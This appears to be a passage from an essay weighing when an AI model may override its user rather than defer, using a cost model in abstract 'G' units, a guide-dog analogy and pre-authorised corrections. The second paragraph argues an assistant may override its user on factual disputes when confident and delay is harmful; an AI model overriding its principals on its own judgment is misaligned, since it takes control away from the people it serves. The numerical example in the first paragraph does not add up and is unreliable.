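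The standard requires little evidence where mistakes do little harm, which is where that objection is strongest. If a wrong override loses 4G, the assistant needs only 14 cases without an error. Deferring during those cases means a one-time loss of about 10.5G for an assistant that is right in 95% of disputes. An assistant that is right in only 75% of disputes would lose 0.25G per dispute if it overrode without a test, or 250G over 1,000 disputes. When a wrong override could destroy a company's data, the evidence takes far longer to collect, but asking first usually delays the work by only a few minutes.

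An assistant has a good case for overriding its user when it has a strong record in similar disputes, the disagreement is about facts, and waiting for an answer would do serious harm. The case is stronger if the assistant overrides by stopping, as the guide dog does, because the user can usually resume what they were doing. Deferring is better when the disagreement is about what the user wants, when the assistant has no relevant record, or when a wrong override would be hard to undo and there is time to ask.

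Harm to other people is a separate case because a user cannot consent on their behalf. An assistant may be right to refuse to help with such harm even if it understands the user's wishes perfectly. But refusing is much less drastic than secretly taking a different action, which could injure the same people if the assistant has misread the situation.

Users can also decide in advance what the assistant may correct without asking. Someone who is tired of questions can tell it to fix spelling and dates but leave names and prices alone. The assistant may still get a date wrong, but the user has told it to correct dates and accepted that risk.
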